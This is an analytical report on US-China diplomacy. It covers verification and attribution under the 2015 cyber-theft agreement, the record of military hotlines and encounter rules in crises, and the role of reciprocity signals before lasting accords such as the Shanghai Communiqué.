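The agreement's only form of verification was attribution, which means identifying who carried out an intrusion. Attribution requires no access to the other country and can identify groups quite well. FireEye's analysts look for shared tools, language settings in the malicious software, the hours the intruders work, and file paths that programmers leave in their code. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States deliberately revealed how much better it had become at attribution, and Lewis thinks China noticed.

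Identifying the group behind a theft does not prove a breach of the agreement. An American official would have to show that a particular group carried out the theft, that it works in China, that the Chinese government directed or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help companies. If the official is 90 percent sure of each claim, given the ones before, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That may be enough for a diplomatic protest, but it is weak support for sanctions.

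In practice, the last two steps are well below 90 percent. FireEye doubted that the Chinese state consistently directed the 72 groups it tracked, because they ranged from soldiers and contractors to patriotic volunteers and criminals. Lewis adds that some army units stole secrets on the side and sold them to Chinese companies. Beijing was arguably breaking the pledge if it knew about this trade and let it continue, but the theft may not have counted as a violation if it didn't know.

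Intent is even harder to establish, because it usually becomes clear only from how the data is used afterwards. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. Both the Chinese navy and a Chinese phone maker could use such software. FireEye wrote that it could not classify cases like this without seeing how the data was ultimately used. Hacks of large South Korean and Japanese manufacturers pose the same problem, since many of these companies also supply their countries' armed forces (The Cipher Brief).

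A stolen frontier model would be an extreme case, because an army and a software company could both use it immediately. If an AI agreement borrowed the 2015 test of intent, a government caught with the model could say it had taken the model for defence.

Even when the United States has good evidence, it may not want to publish it, because documenting proof could compromise intelligence, as the law firm Akin Gump warned in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. The public then has to trust the accuser. China has made public accusations too. In May 2015 a Chinese security company published a report on OceanLotus, a foreign hacking campaign against China, and the Foreign Ministry was using it within days. One Chinese commentator was delighted that Beijing could now tell other countries, "We've been attacked for three years" (Council on Foreign Relations). There is no neutral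 body whose attributions both governments accept.

### The American verdict of 2018

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative claimed, in a 215-page report making the case for tariffs, that China had violated the agreement. It also accused China of more than a decade of intrusions into American commercial networks (Asia Times). The report's only specific example from after 2015 was a 2017 indictment (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In that case prosecutors charged three men connected with Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou, but did not accuse the Chinese government.

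Other American officials were less sure. That July the State Department told Mitchell only that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence. Christopher Painter, formerly the department's top cyber official, said the trade report did not make clear that China had violated the agreement. Lewis said most people thought the deal was holding. Lin thought a report that summer from the government's counterintelligence centre implied that the agreement may have reduced the kind of theft it targeted.

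The American case became much stronger at the end of the year. In November an NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men who it said had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. They allegedly belonged to a group called APT10, which broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach the firms' clients. American officials called this a violation of Xi's promise. Britain said China was not keeping its separate promise to London or its G20 commitment, so the spread of the norm had at least given American allies grounds for their own complaints.

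China's Foreign Ministry said the Americans had fabricated the charges and that China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. It also pointed to American surveillance of foreign governments and companies. No court has tested the evidence, because the defendants are in China, but the indictment links the hackers to a named government office, which the Boyusec indictment did not. Some of the victims were oil and gas or manufacturing companies, where a commercial motive is plausible, but the group also took personal data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which is ordinary espionage. China probably broke the agreement, though the public evidence of government involvement is better than the evidence of commercial intent.

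### Why did the hacking fall?

**American pressure.** The decline in hacking began within weeks of the May 2014 indictments, which fits Lewis's view that they had a powerful effect. Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, also gave some credit to the threat of sanctions. That threat can explain why China signed in September 2015, but not why the hacking began to fall more than a year earlier. But unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* in 2015 that the indictments had pushed much of the activity from the army to the Ministry of State Security, which the United States accused of hacking in 2018.

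Xi was meanwhile tightening his control of the army. From 2013 his anti-corruption campaign went after officers who used state resources for their own ends, and on 31 December 2015 he put military hacking under a new Strategic Support Force. Soldiers who hacked for private income were an obvious target, whatever Washington did. The new force came too late to start the decline in hacking, but the campaign began early enough that it could have. If this explanation is right, Xi's promise to the Americans conceded little, because he already wanted the same thing from his own generals.

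**Stealthier methods.** FireEye may have detected fewer intrusions partly because hackers got better at hiding them. After a report exposed its main tool in 2014, one group switched to tools that were harder to find. But another group changed nothing while it broke into chemical companies, and FireEye saw no coordinated shift in tactics. APT10 is better evidence for this explanation. The Justice Department says the group's campaign against firms that manage other companies' systems began in about 2014, so it was under way throughout the supposed lull. One such intrusion can expose dozens of companies, but it counts as only one in a simple tally.

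There are still signs of real restraint. One group that had attacked many American organisations up to 2014 apparently stopped doing so, but continued to break into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Restraint explains that pattern better than improved concealment does. In 2018 an industry source told Mitchell of a working consensus that observable theft had "decreased but not gone away". China also had its own reasons to hold back. Its companies were acquiring secrets worth protecting, and its reputation for theft was discouraging foreign firms from putting research centres there.

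Together, the indictments and Xi's purge of the army probably started the decline in hacking. The agreement then probably helped keep the more easily detected hacking down for a year or two by giving Xi a reason to enforce his own rules and the Americans a channel for complaints. Nobody can say how much it contributed. At most, it reduced the more visible theft, while a more careful agency took over some of the rest.

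The wider relationship broke down at about the same time. China had signed to avoid sanctions and protect a summit, and by 2016 it had already received both benefits. When the Trump administration imposed tariffs in 2018, partly because China was hacking American companies, China had less to lose by hacking them. Burke adds that Trump's officials increasingly described economic security as national security, which blurred the distinction between the two on which the agreement depended. But APT10 had been hacking for years before the tariffs, so the trade war can better explain why nobody repaired the agreement than why China first breached it.

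### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The two Chinese campaigns that have most alarmed Washington since then were probably not violations of the agreement. In one, disclosed by Microsoft and the American government in May 2023, a group called Volt Typhoon entered the networks of critical infrastructure, including on Guam. American agencies later said that the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years and were preparing to disrupt water, power, transport and communications in a crisis. This is potentially far more dangerous than stealing trade secrets, but it is not theft of intellectual property. In 2015 both governments also welcomed a UN experts' report that included a norm against peacetime cyber attacks on infrastructure, but that report was also non-binding, and gaining access to a power grid without disrupting it is not yet an attack.

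The hackers behind Salt Typhoon, a campaign that became public in the autumn of 2024, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies and collected call records, including those of people in politics. Both presidents had left this kind of espionage out of the agreement, and the NSA does it too.

The two campaigns are therefore evidence of how little China's 2015 promise covered, not proof that China broke it. China's hackers could give up commercial theft entirely and still do what Americans now fear most. When Volt Typhoon came to light, the dialogue where American officials might have raised complaints had not met for more than five years.

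China denies responsibility for both. In 2024 Chinese agencies published reports calling Volt Typhoon an American invention. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported that at a private meeting in Geneva that December, Chinese officials made remarks that the Americans took as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. China has also become much more willing to make accusations of its own. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and had carried out cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

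The United States has also gone back to holding off on sanctions. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to protect that autumn's trade truce. When Obama shelved his sanctions ten years earlier, he got a written promise about hacking in return. The 2025 truce covered fentanyl and rare earths, and neither government announced a new promise about hacking.

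By 2026 the dispute over commercial theft had moved to frontier AI, which was the subject of that year's White House memo. The wording of the 2015 agreement fits this dispute poorly because a company can copy much of what a model does without breaking into anything. It can ask the model a very large number of questions through ordinary accounts and train another model on the answers. It is unclear whether this is "cyber-enabled theft."

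## Do hotlines and rules for military encounters work when they are needed?

The United States and China have two telephone links for emergencies, one between their presidents and one between their defence chiefs. They also hold regular talks on safety at sea and have agreed on written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. In four crises between 1999 and 2023, American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and got through late or not at all. The routine talks have done better, since the two militaries have resumed them after every suspension.

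### The lines, the talks and the rules

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the presidential hotline to the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, after which the two governments began negotiating. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced it in April 1998, and Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used it that May to discuss India's nuclear tests.

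The Defense Telephone Link took longer to arrange. SpaceWar's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline* reports that the United States suggested it in 2003. The two sides agreed to it only in February 2008. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a recent promotion, as Baker reported in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

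"Hotline" is a slightly misleading name for this link between the American and Chinese defence chiefs. One side must request a call in advance, and the two chiefs talk only if the other side accepts and agrees on a time. The line between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, began in 1963 as a text link that operators at both ends staffed around the clock.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also from 1998, sets up meetings but contains no rules of behaviour. The U.S. Department of Defense and Chinese Ministry of National Defense signed it in Beijing that January to establish "a consultation mechanism to strengthen military maritime safety". An admiral or general from each side leads two or three days of talks each year, which the countries take turns hosting. Working groups of specialists study particular subjects, and the two sides can arrange special meetings on specific concerns.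 They have to agree on the agenda, and they keep the details confidential. A side that cannot attend only has to notify the other in writing, and either side can leave the agreement with three months' notice.

American officials hoped these talks would narrow a legal disagreement described in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States holds that foreign forces may still operate and gather intelligence there, while China holds that such surveillance needs its consent or at least must respect its security. China has ratified the convention. The United States has not, but it accepts most of it as customary law. Neither country has changed its position much since 1998.

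In November 2014 the two governments announced two non-binding memoranda. Under the first, they notify each other of major military activities. Its original annexes covered new defence policies and the observation of exercises, so it did not require notice of a missile launch. The second contains rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but at first only the rules for ships were complete.

The negotiators finished the air rules in September 2015, in a new annex. Under these rules, pilots should keep a safe distance, avoid reckless manoeuvres and refrain from rude language and gestures. The annex sets no minimum distance in metres, so the two sides can dispute whether almost any close approach was safe. Another annex from that year covers how to use the defence link in a military crisis, and the two sides added video to the link.

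### Four crises

| Crisis | Who tried to call | Chinese response | First conversation at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999: US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton | Jiang refused the call | A week after the bombing |
| April 2001: mid-air collision near Hainan | US ambassador in Beijing | Foreign Ministry did not respond at first | 12 hours after the collision |
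| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Defence secretary and chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Neither got through | Defence chiefs: November 2022; top officers: December 2023 |
| February 2023: Chinese balloon over the US | Defence secretary | China declined the call | April 2024 |

An American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese citizens. The United States said it had mistaken the embassy for another building, which many Chinese people still do not believe. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for several days. Meanwhile, crowds besieged the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts. The presidential hotline, barely a year old, presumably worked, but Jiang had good political reasons not to be seen accepting an apology too quickly.

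**Hainan.** On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, which made him unusually well qualified to discuss the collision. Freeman and McFarland report that China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to respond to him.

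Diplomats then settled the matter through the embassy, with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. This time the restrictions on military contacts afterwards came mainly from Washington, under Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Even so, the two sides met in Guam that September to discuss the collision, using the maritime agreement's provision for special meetings. They held their annual session in Shanghai the following April, in what the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) called "a professional and cooperative atmosphere".

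**Taiwan.** House Speaker Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taipei on 2 August 2022. China fired missiles into the sea around Taiwan, and on 5 August it cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks between defence policy officials and the military maritime consultations. It also suspended cooperation on drugs, climate and several kinds of crime. The defence link was not on the list, but Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their counterparts.

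A call might not have changed much, because a phone line can correct a misunderstanding and there was hardly any to correct. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had talked for more than two hours on 28 July, and each knew what the other thought of the visit. American officials who spoke to Freeman and McFarland compared the situation to "watching two trains on a collision path".

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. China called it a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked that day for a call with his Chinese counterpart, General Wei Fenghe, over the defence link. Americans had thought the link existed for this kind of event, but China refused the call. Its Defence Ministry later said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". The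 two countries' top diplomats met in Munich two weeks later, but Austin did not have another substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister for 14 months (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*).

The caller was American in all four crises, including the one in which an American bomb had killed Chinese citizens.

### A call that got through

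In the autumn of 2020 Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might attack China to help himself in the coming election. Milley used the defence link to tell his counterpart that the United States would not attack. Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track II participants, who had passed the Chinese fears on to the Pentagon.

The comparison with the balloon suggests that China takes calls when it badly wants the information. In 2020 it thought an attack might be imminent, and Milley could tell it that none was coming. In 2023 it already knew what had happened, so Austin's call would have been awkward and told it little. Milley's message was much the same as one the United States gave in June 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan. An American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart in Warsaw that the United States would not support one. They were meeting in regular talks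 that the Eisenhower administration had begun in the 1950s, when neither government recognised the other.

Belgrade fits less well, since Clinton was also calling to reassure. But Jiang faced a public that was already furious, while in 2020 the Chinese public was unaware of any reason for anger.

The public record probably makes the hotlines look worse than they are. American officials complain when a call goes unanswered, so the press hears about it within days, while a call that calms people down can stay secret. Milley's became public only when two journalists described it in a book a year later. Trump then accused him of treason, which may make the next American general less willing to call.

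Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

### Risky intercepts

An intercept is not dangerous in itself. Air forces routinely send fighters to identify and follow foreign military aircraft near their coasts, and American pilots do it too. The Pentagon counts an intercept as "coercive and risky" when the pilot flies recklessly, approaches too fast or too close, or releases flares or chaff, the strips of material that confuse radar. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon raises alarm over Chinese military's 'sharp increase in coercive and risky' behavior* reports that Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, gave roughly this list in a briefing.

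The United States documented more than 180 such intercepts of its aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023). Ratner said that was more than in the whole decade before. That is about 90 a year, compared with fewer than 18 previously. The 2015 air rules were in force throughout, and China had not renounced them.

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to resume military talks at all levels. A year later, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) said that China had reduced its risky intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023. Its public summary gives no new figure, so outsiders cannot tell how large the drop was. The Pentagon also does not say how many patrols it flew in either period, so fewer American flights could explain the drop without any change in how Chinese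 pilots behaved.

If the fall was real, the maritime talks cannot have started it, because they did not resume until April 2024, when officers met in Honolulu for the first round since December 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024). More likely, Xi wanted a calmer relationship, and that led to both the talks and the safer flying. The Pentagon had also published videos of intercepts a month before the summit, which may have embarrassed Beijing.

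The Pentagon added that China was still making unsafe manoeuvres near the forces of American allies. If so, Chinese pilots knew how to fly safely and their commanders could make them do it, at least around American aircraft. The surge of 2021 to 2023 then looks more like policy than poor training. In that case, rules that only explain how to fly safely are of limited help, but a political decision can bring the risk down quickly.

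**China's objection.** Beijing argues that the patrols cause the danger. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace and mind their own business. Chinese officials often point out that these encounters happen off China's coast, not California's.

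Fewer American patrols would mean fewer intercepts, so the argument is right about the numbers. It is less persuasive legally, because China sent a surveillance ship into the American economic zone off Hawaii in 2014, and the United States accepted that it had a right to be there. The argument also does not explain the flares, since a Chinese pilot who objects to an American patrol can follow it at a safe distance and complain by radio. However, the American count measures only how Chinese pilots fly, so it entirely leaves out China's grievance about where American pilots fly.

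### Notice of a missile test

On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than 40 years. China gave the United States some notice. The Pentagon called this a step in the right direction and asked for a regular arrangement for such notice. Japan complained that it had received no proper warning.

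Advance notice of missile launches is useful because early-warning satellites can detect a launch within seconds but cannot show whether the warhead is real. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) treats that agreement as a model because it has survived extreme political tension. China has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has none with the United States, and it has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which more than 140 countries promise to announce launches.

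So China already accepts launch notices in principle. It may have warned Washington in 2024 simply because a mistake would have been dangerous for China itself. A launch notice also requires less of Beijing than a hotline does, because China chooses when to send it, the message is a few lines long and nobody has to reply. The warning came two months after China broke off talks on nuclear risks over US arms sales to Taiwan, which suggests that it did not see the notice as a favour to withhold. But one notice does not establish a regular practice, and without an agreement China can skip the next one without breaking a promise.

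### Why China does not answer

Part of the reason is how Chinese officials make decisions. Freeman and McFarland explain that information in China's system flows mainly downwards, and that a junior official who talked to foreigners on his own initiative could be accused of foreign influence. Officials therefore don't want to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. This could well explain the 12 hours in 2001, but not the 14 months after the balloon, when the leadership had already decided to refuse.

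In the writings that Freeman and McFarland cite, Chinese strategists also tend to see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, sometimes by raising tension in a controlled way. Silence can help them do this. If an American defence secretary is anxious to talk, refusing him signals anger without using force and has no immediate downside for China. The danger is that both sides may have forces moving in the meantime.

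*Seatbelts for Speeders* takes its title from a stronger objection, that even a reliable hotline would be bad for China. Beijing wants fewer American patrols near its coast. If both sides knew that a phone call could contain any accident, the United States could fly those patrols with less to fear, much as a driver wearing a seatbelt might go faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose American aircraft fly 1,000 patrols a year, one patrol in 10,000 ends in a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. The chance of fighting in a given year is then about 1 percent. A hotline that halved the chance of a collision leading to fighting would cut this to 0.5 percent. But if the United States felt safe enough to double its patrols, the chance would return to 1 percent, and China would face twice as many American patrols off its coast.

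The argument's weak point is the assumption that American patrols depend on the hotline. The two militaries barely spoke for most of the period from August 2022 to November 2023, and the United States kept flying, as the intercept count shows. A Chinese strategist could reply that the Americans might have flown even more with a dependable line, but there seems to be no evidence for that. The argument does describe American intentions fairly accurately. The U.S. Department of Defense wants open lines to ensure that "competition does not veer into conflict", a goal which implies that the competition, patrols included, will continue. China says it wants to deal with the "root cause" instead, by which it means American policy on matters such as Taiwan.

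Some Chinese scholars add that the Soviet comparison is poor. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Moscow and Washington were military equals, whereas China is weaker and so cannot be as open about managing crises. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that China prioritizes building and concealing its ability to retaliate over reassurance. But China has not become more open as its forces have grown, either about managing crises or about its nuclear weapons.

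Before the defence link existed, the Hudson Institute's *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little* called the idea unobjectionable but predicted, largely correctly so far, that a hotline would do little about the differences in how the two militaries respond to emergencies.

A text-only hotline might help with some of these problems. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, has proposed one on which a duty officer could confirm receipt of a message without replying to it. Junior Chinese officers who are not allowed to speak for their government could still do this, and the Americans would at least know that someone had read their message. The hotline would not help if a Chinese leader chose not to respond.

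### Why the talks come back

Routine talks are much less demanding because officers arrive with approved positions on an agenda that both sides settled weeks earlier, and they do not have to decide anything on the spot. The maritime agreement is also easy to pause. China cancelled the talks in 2022 without terminating the agreement, so the two sides did not have to renegotiate it when talks resumed in 2024.

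Beijing can also use the talks as leverage, suspending them to punish Washington over Taiwan and later offering to restart them when it wants a successful summit. This works because the Americans have generally wanted the talks more. A hotline is less useful for this purpose because agreeing to answer a phone in a future emergency gives a leader nothing to announce.

The talks resume when the relationship improves, and that improvement may account for most of any reduction in accidents, so their resumption is weak evidence that they prevent accidents. The talks probably still have some value. Officers who have spent three days reviewing last year's near-misses know which manoeuvres alarm the other side, and the annual review gives each military a place to complain about particular cases, which the 1982 communiqué on Taiwan arms sales never provided.

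The talks have also become somewhat harder to disrupt. In November 2024 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos, as Robertson reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, but the two navies still held their annual maritime session that month. Trump approved a record arms package for Taiwan in December 2025, and the next maritime meeting still took place in Hawaii in May 2026. China seems lately to have preferred refusing a ministerial meeting to cancelling a meeting of specialists, though it has not faced anything as provocative as the Pelosi visit since.

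### The channels in 2025 and 2026

The maritime groups met in April and November 2025 and in May and November 2026. A separate group on crisis communication, which the two militaries set up in 2020, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon calls these talks annual, but by China's count this was only the fourth round. A Pentagon director for China and a Chinese senior colonel led the two sides, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Officials of that rank can design a hotline but would not decide whether to answer a call on it.

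American officials are still dissatisfied. The Watch, a US military magazine, judged that the talks of 2024 and 2025 had not produced a reliable crisis link, and quoted Campbell's complaint that China had "resisted establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road". That complaint is too strong, because China agreed to fairly detailed rules in 2014 and 2015. It has, however, resisted making rules binding and using the hotlines.

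After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The presidential link was 28 years old by 19 November, when Xi called in Shenzhen for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

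This time the delay may come from the US side. In mid-November Dmitry Tserkovny (2026) relayed in the Russian magazine *Profil* a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks on the memorandum. The negotiators had hoped to finish before Shenzhen, but by early December there was no public sign that the memorandum had been signed. Neither government has published a draft, so outsiders do not know whether it would commit either side to answer a call within a fixed time.

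## What signals of reciprocity came before the deals that lasted?

The United States and China have usually made concessions to each other before signing agreements. Washington eased its rules on travel to China more than two years before the Shanghai Communiqué, and in 2023 it took a Chinese police institute off a sanctions list to get help with fentanyl. Such steps are reciprocity signals, which the other side can observe and which invite a matching step by showing that the sender is willing to give something up. Such signals came before several of the accords that lasted. But China promised its most effective drug control, the 2019 ban on fentanyl drugs as a class, during a tariff war, and some of the friendliest summits produced very little.

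### When to believe a gesture

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a government to get out of an arms race with a rival it does not trust. The government should take a small step without waiting for a deal, announce it beforehand as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite a response. It should keep taking such steps for a long time even if the rival does not respond, but accept larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. Osgood called the method GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

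The American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) compared Osgood's rules, known as GRIT, with the events of 1963. That June President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, and within ten days negotiators had agreed on the Moscow hotline. By autumn the exchange was stalling, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. Kennedy's national security adviser had not heard of GRIT at the time, so the episode fits the theory but was not a planned test of it.

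A hostile government can also make small friendly gestures. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) uses a mathematical model to show that gestures can still build trust, but only when trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A gesture that only a trustworthy government would risk is then good evidence of trustworthiness.

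Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is trustworthy. If a trustworthy Beijing would take some risky step 80 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 percent of the time, then seeing the step should raise Washington's estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 percent.

If the step is so easy that an untrustworthy Beijing would take it 70 percent of the time, as is true of most summit toasts, the estimate rises only to 33 percent.

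*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by moving troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing at home to break. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war. He was mainly studying how leaders show resolve, but the distinction is useful for friendly steps too. For example, cancelling a profitable export contract sinks a cost, while announcing a visit to Beijing on television ties a president's hands.

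Governments find it harder to prove good intentions than to prove resolve. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) points out that a rising power may cooperate only until it is stronger, which is what many Americans suspect of China. A convincing gesture can also leave a sincere government vulnerable, so it may not dare to make one. The receiver often cannot tell which issue motivated the gesture. A Chinese concession on drugs might show concern about drugs, or China might have made it in exchange for a tariff cut.

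### What the event counts found

Political scientists have tested whether the United States and China return each other's favours. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) used three event datasets to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. To build such datasets, researchers record each public action by one government toward another that appears in news reports, then score it from hostile to cooperative.

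Goldstein and Freeman then used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each government's behaviour from the recent behaviour of all of them. In simplified form, with only one earlier period, the equation for China's behaviour toward the United States is

*C*ₜ = *aC*ₜ₋₁ + *bU*ₜ₋₁ + effects of the other four relationships + error.

Here *C* is how cooperative China is toward the United States, and *U* is how cooperative the United States is toward China. A large *a* means that China mostly keeps doing what it did before, which political scientists call inertia. A large *b* means that China responds in kind to what the United States does.

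Goldstein and Freeman found both inertia and reciprocity in the behaviour of the United States, the Soviet Union and China. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010), a review of this research, reports that none of the three became more cooperative after receiving hostility. Goldstein and Freeman also closely examined six cooperative initiatives, including Nixon's trip to China, and concluded that relations had improved in a "two steps forward, one step back" pattern. Their later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), described the behaviour of all three countries as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity.

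Other researchers found less reciprocity. In a 1990 study that Crescenzi and colleagues also review, Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward found no short-term reciprocity among the three powers. Each government mostly followed its own past behaviour, and relations drifted around a long-run level and returned to it after a crisis. Goldstein himself reported in 1995 that reciprocity between the United States and China was weak and inertia strong. But he also reported that, in a formal model, returning part of a favour sustains cooperation nearly as well as returning all of it if two governments care enough about the future.

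These studies use event data, which record public actions, so they miss the most important messages of the American opening to China, which were sent in secret from 1969 to 1971. The statistics also cannot separate a response to a friendly gesture from a response to something else that happened at the same time, such as a Soviet threat to both countries. But the studies do suggest that if inertia is strong, a gesture may get no visible answer for months and still not have failed.

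### From a $100 allowance to the Shanghai Communiqué

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States had banned almost all trade with China and kept naval patrols in the Taiwan Strait since 1950. That March, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in a border river. In August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. China therefore had an urgent reason to want fewer enemies, and Nixon wanted help getting out of Vietnam.

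The United States began with a small step. On 21 July 1969 the State Department made it easier for members of Congress, journalists, scholars, doctors and some others to travel to China, and it let American tourists bring home $100 worth of Chinese goods. Washington asked for nothing in return and could have reversed the change with another announcement. On 1 August Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, who was on good terms with both governments, to tell Beijing that he wanted better relations.

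That autumn the Navy ended its permanent patrol of the Taiwan Strait by two destroyers, and Kissinger used the Pakistani channel to let China know. Other American warships kept passing through the strait, and the Pentagon was looking for savings anyway. Ending the patrol was still a bigger concession than changing the travel rules, because it upset Taiwan, an American ally. It also concerned the issue China cared about most, so Beijing could easily see what the gesture was about.

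China's early answers were modest too. In December 1969 it released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters that February. The two countries' ambassadors resumed their meetings in Warsaw in January 1970. At those talks, the US side offered to send a representative to Beijing and said it hoped to reduce US forces on Taiwan as tensions in the region fell.

Then in May 1970 China cancelled the next Warsaw meeting because American troops had entered Cambodia. Washington did not restore the travel rules or the patrol in retaliation, and Nixon tried the Pakistani channel again that October. This was close to Osgood's advice to keep going, and it fits computer simulations by Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod that Crescenzi and colleagues describe. In the simulations, players usually copied each other's last move, but one time in a hundred they made the opposite move by mistake. A strategy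 that sometimes forgave a hostile move did better than one that always retaliated, because it avoided long runs of retaliation after a single mistake.

In October 1970 Mao Zedong sent Washington a signal by having the American journalist Edgar Snow stand beside him at the National Day parade. Kissinger later admitted that Washington had missed the point, which shows that a sincere signal can fail if the receiver doesn't recognise it. In December Premier Zhou Enlai replied through Pakistan that China would receive a special envoy to discuss Taiwan.

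In March 1971 the United States dropped its last passport restrictions on travel to China. In April, at the world table tennis championships in Japan, China invited the American team to visit. Zhou received the players in Beijing on 14 April, and on the same day Nixon announced that he would relax the trade embargo. He published a list of permitted exports in June. Kissinger secretly visited China in July, and on 15 July Nixon announced on television that he would go too.

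By then Nixon could not easily back out, since cancelling the visit would have been humiliating. He also angered conservatives in his own party and shocked Japan, which had almost no warning. Mao took a comparable risk by hosting the leader his government had denounced for years, while American forces were still fighting his allies in Vietnam.

Osgood's plan called for governments to announce their steps publicly beforehand, but Nixon and Mao exchanged their riskiest messages in secret and went public only when each was fairly sure how the other would respond. Secrecy let either side back out without losing face, and it kept Congress and Taiwan from objecting until the visit was almost settled.

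On 27 February 1972, 31 months after the change to the travel rules, the two governments finished the Shanghai Communiqué. It contained one American promise that China could see being kept, which was to progressively reduce US forces and installations on Taiwan "as the tension in the area diminishes". The condition was vague, but the last American forces left in 1979, as part of the deal that established diplomatic relations.

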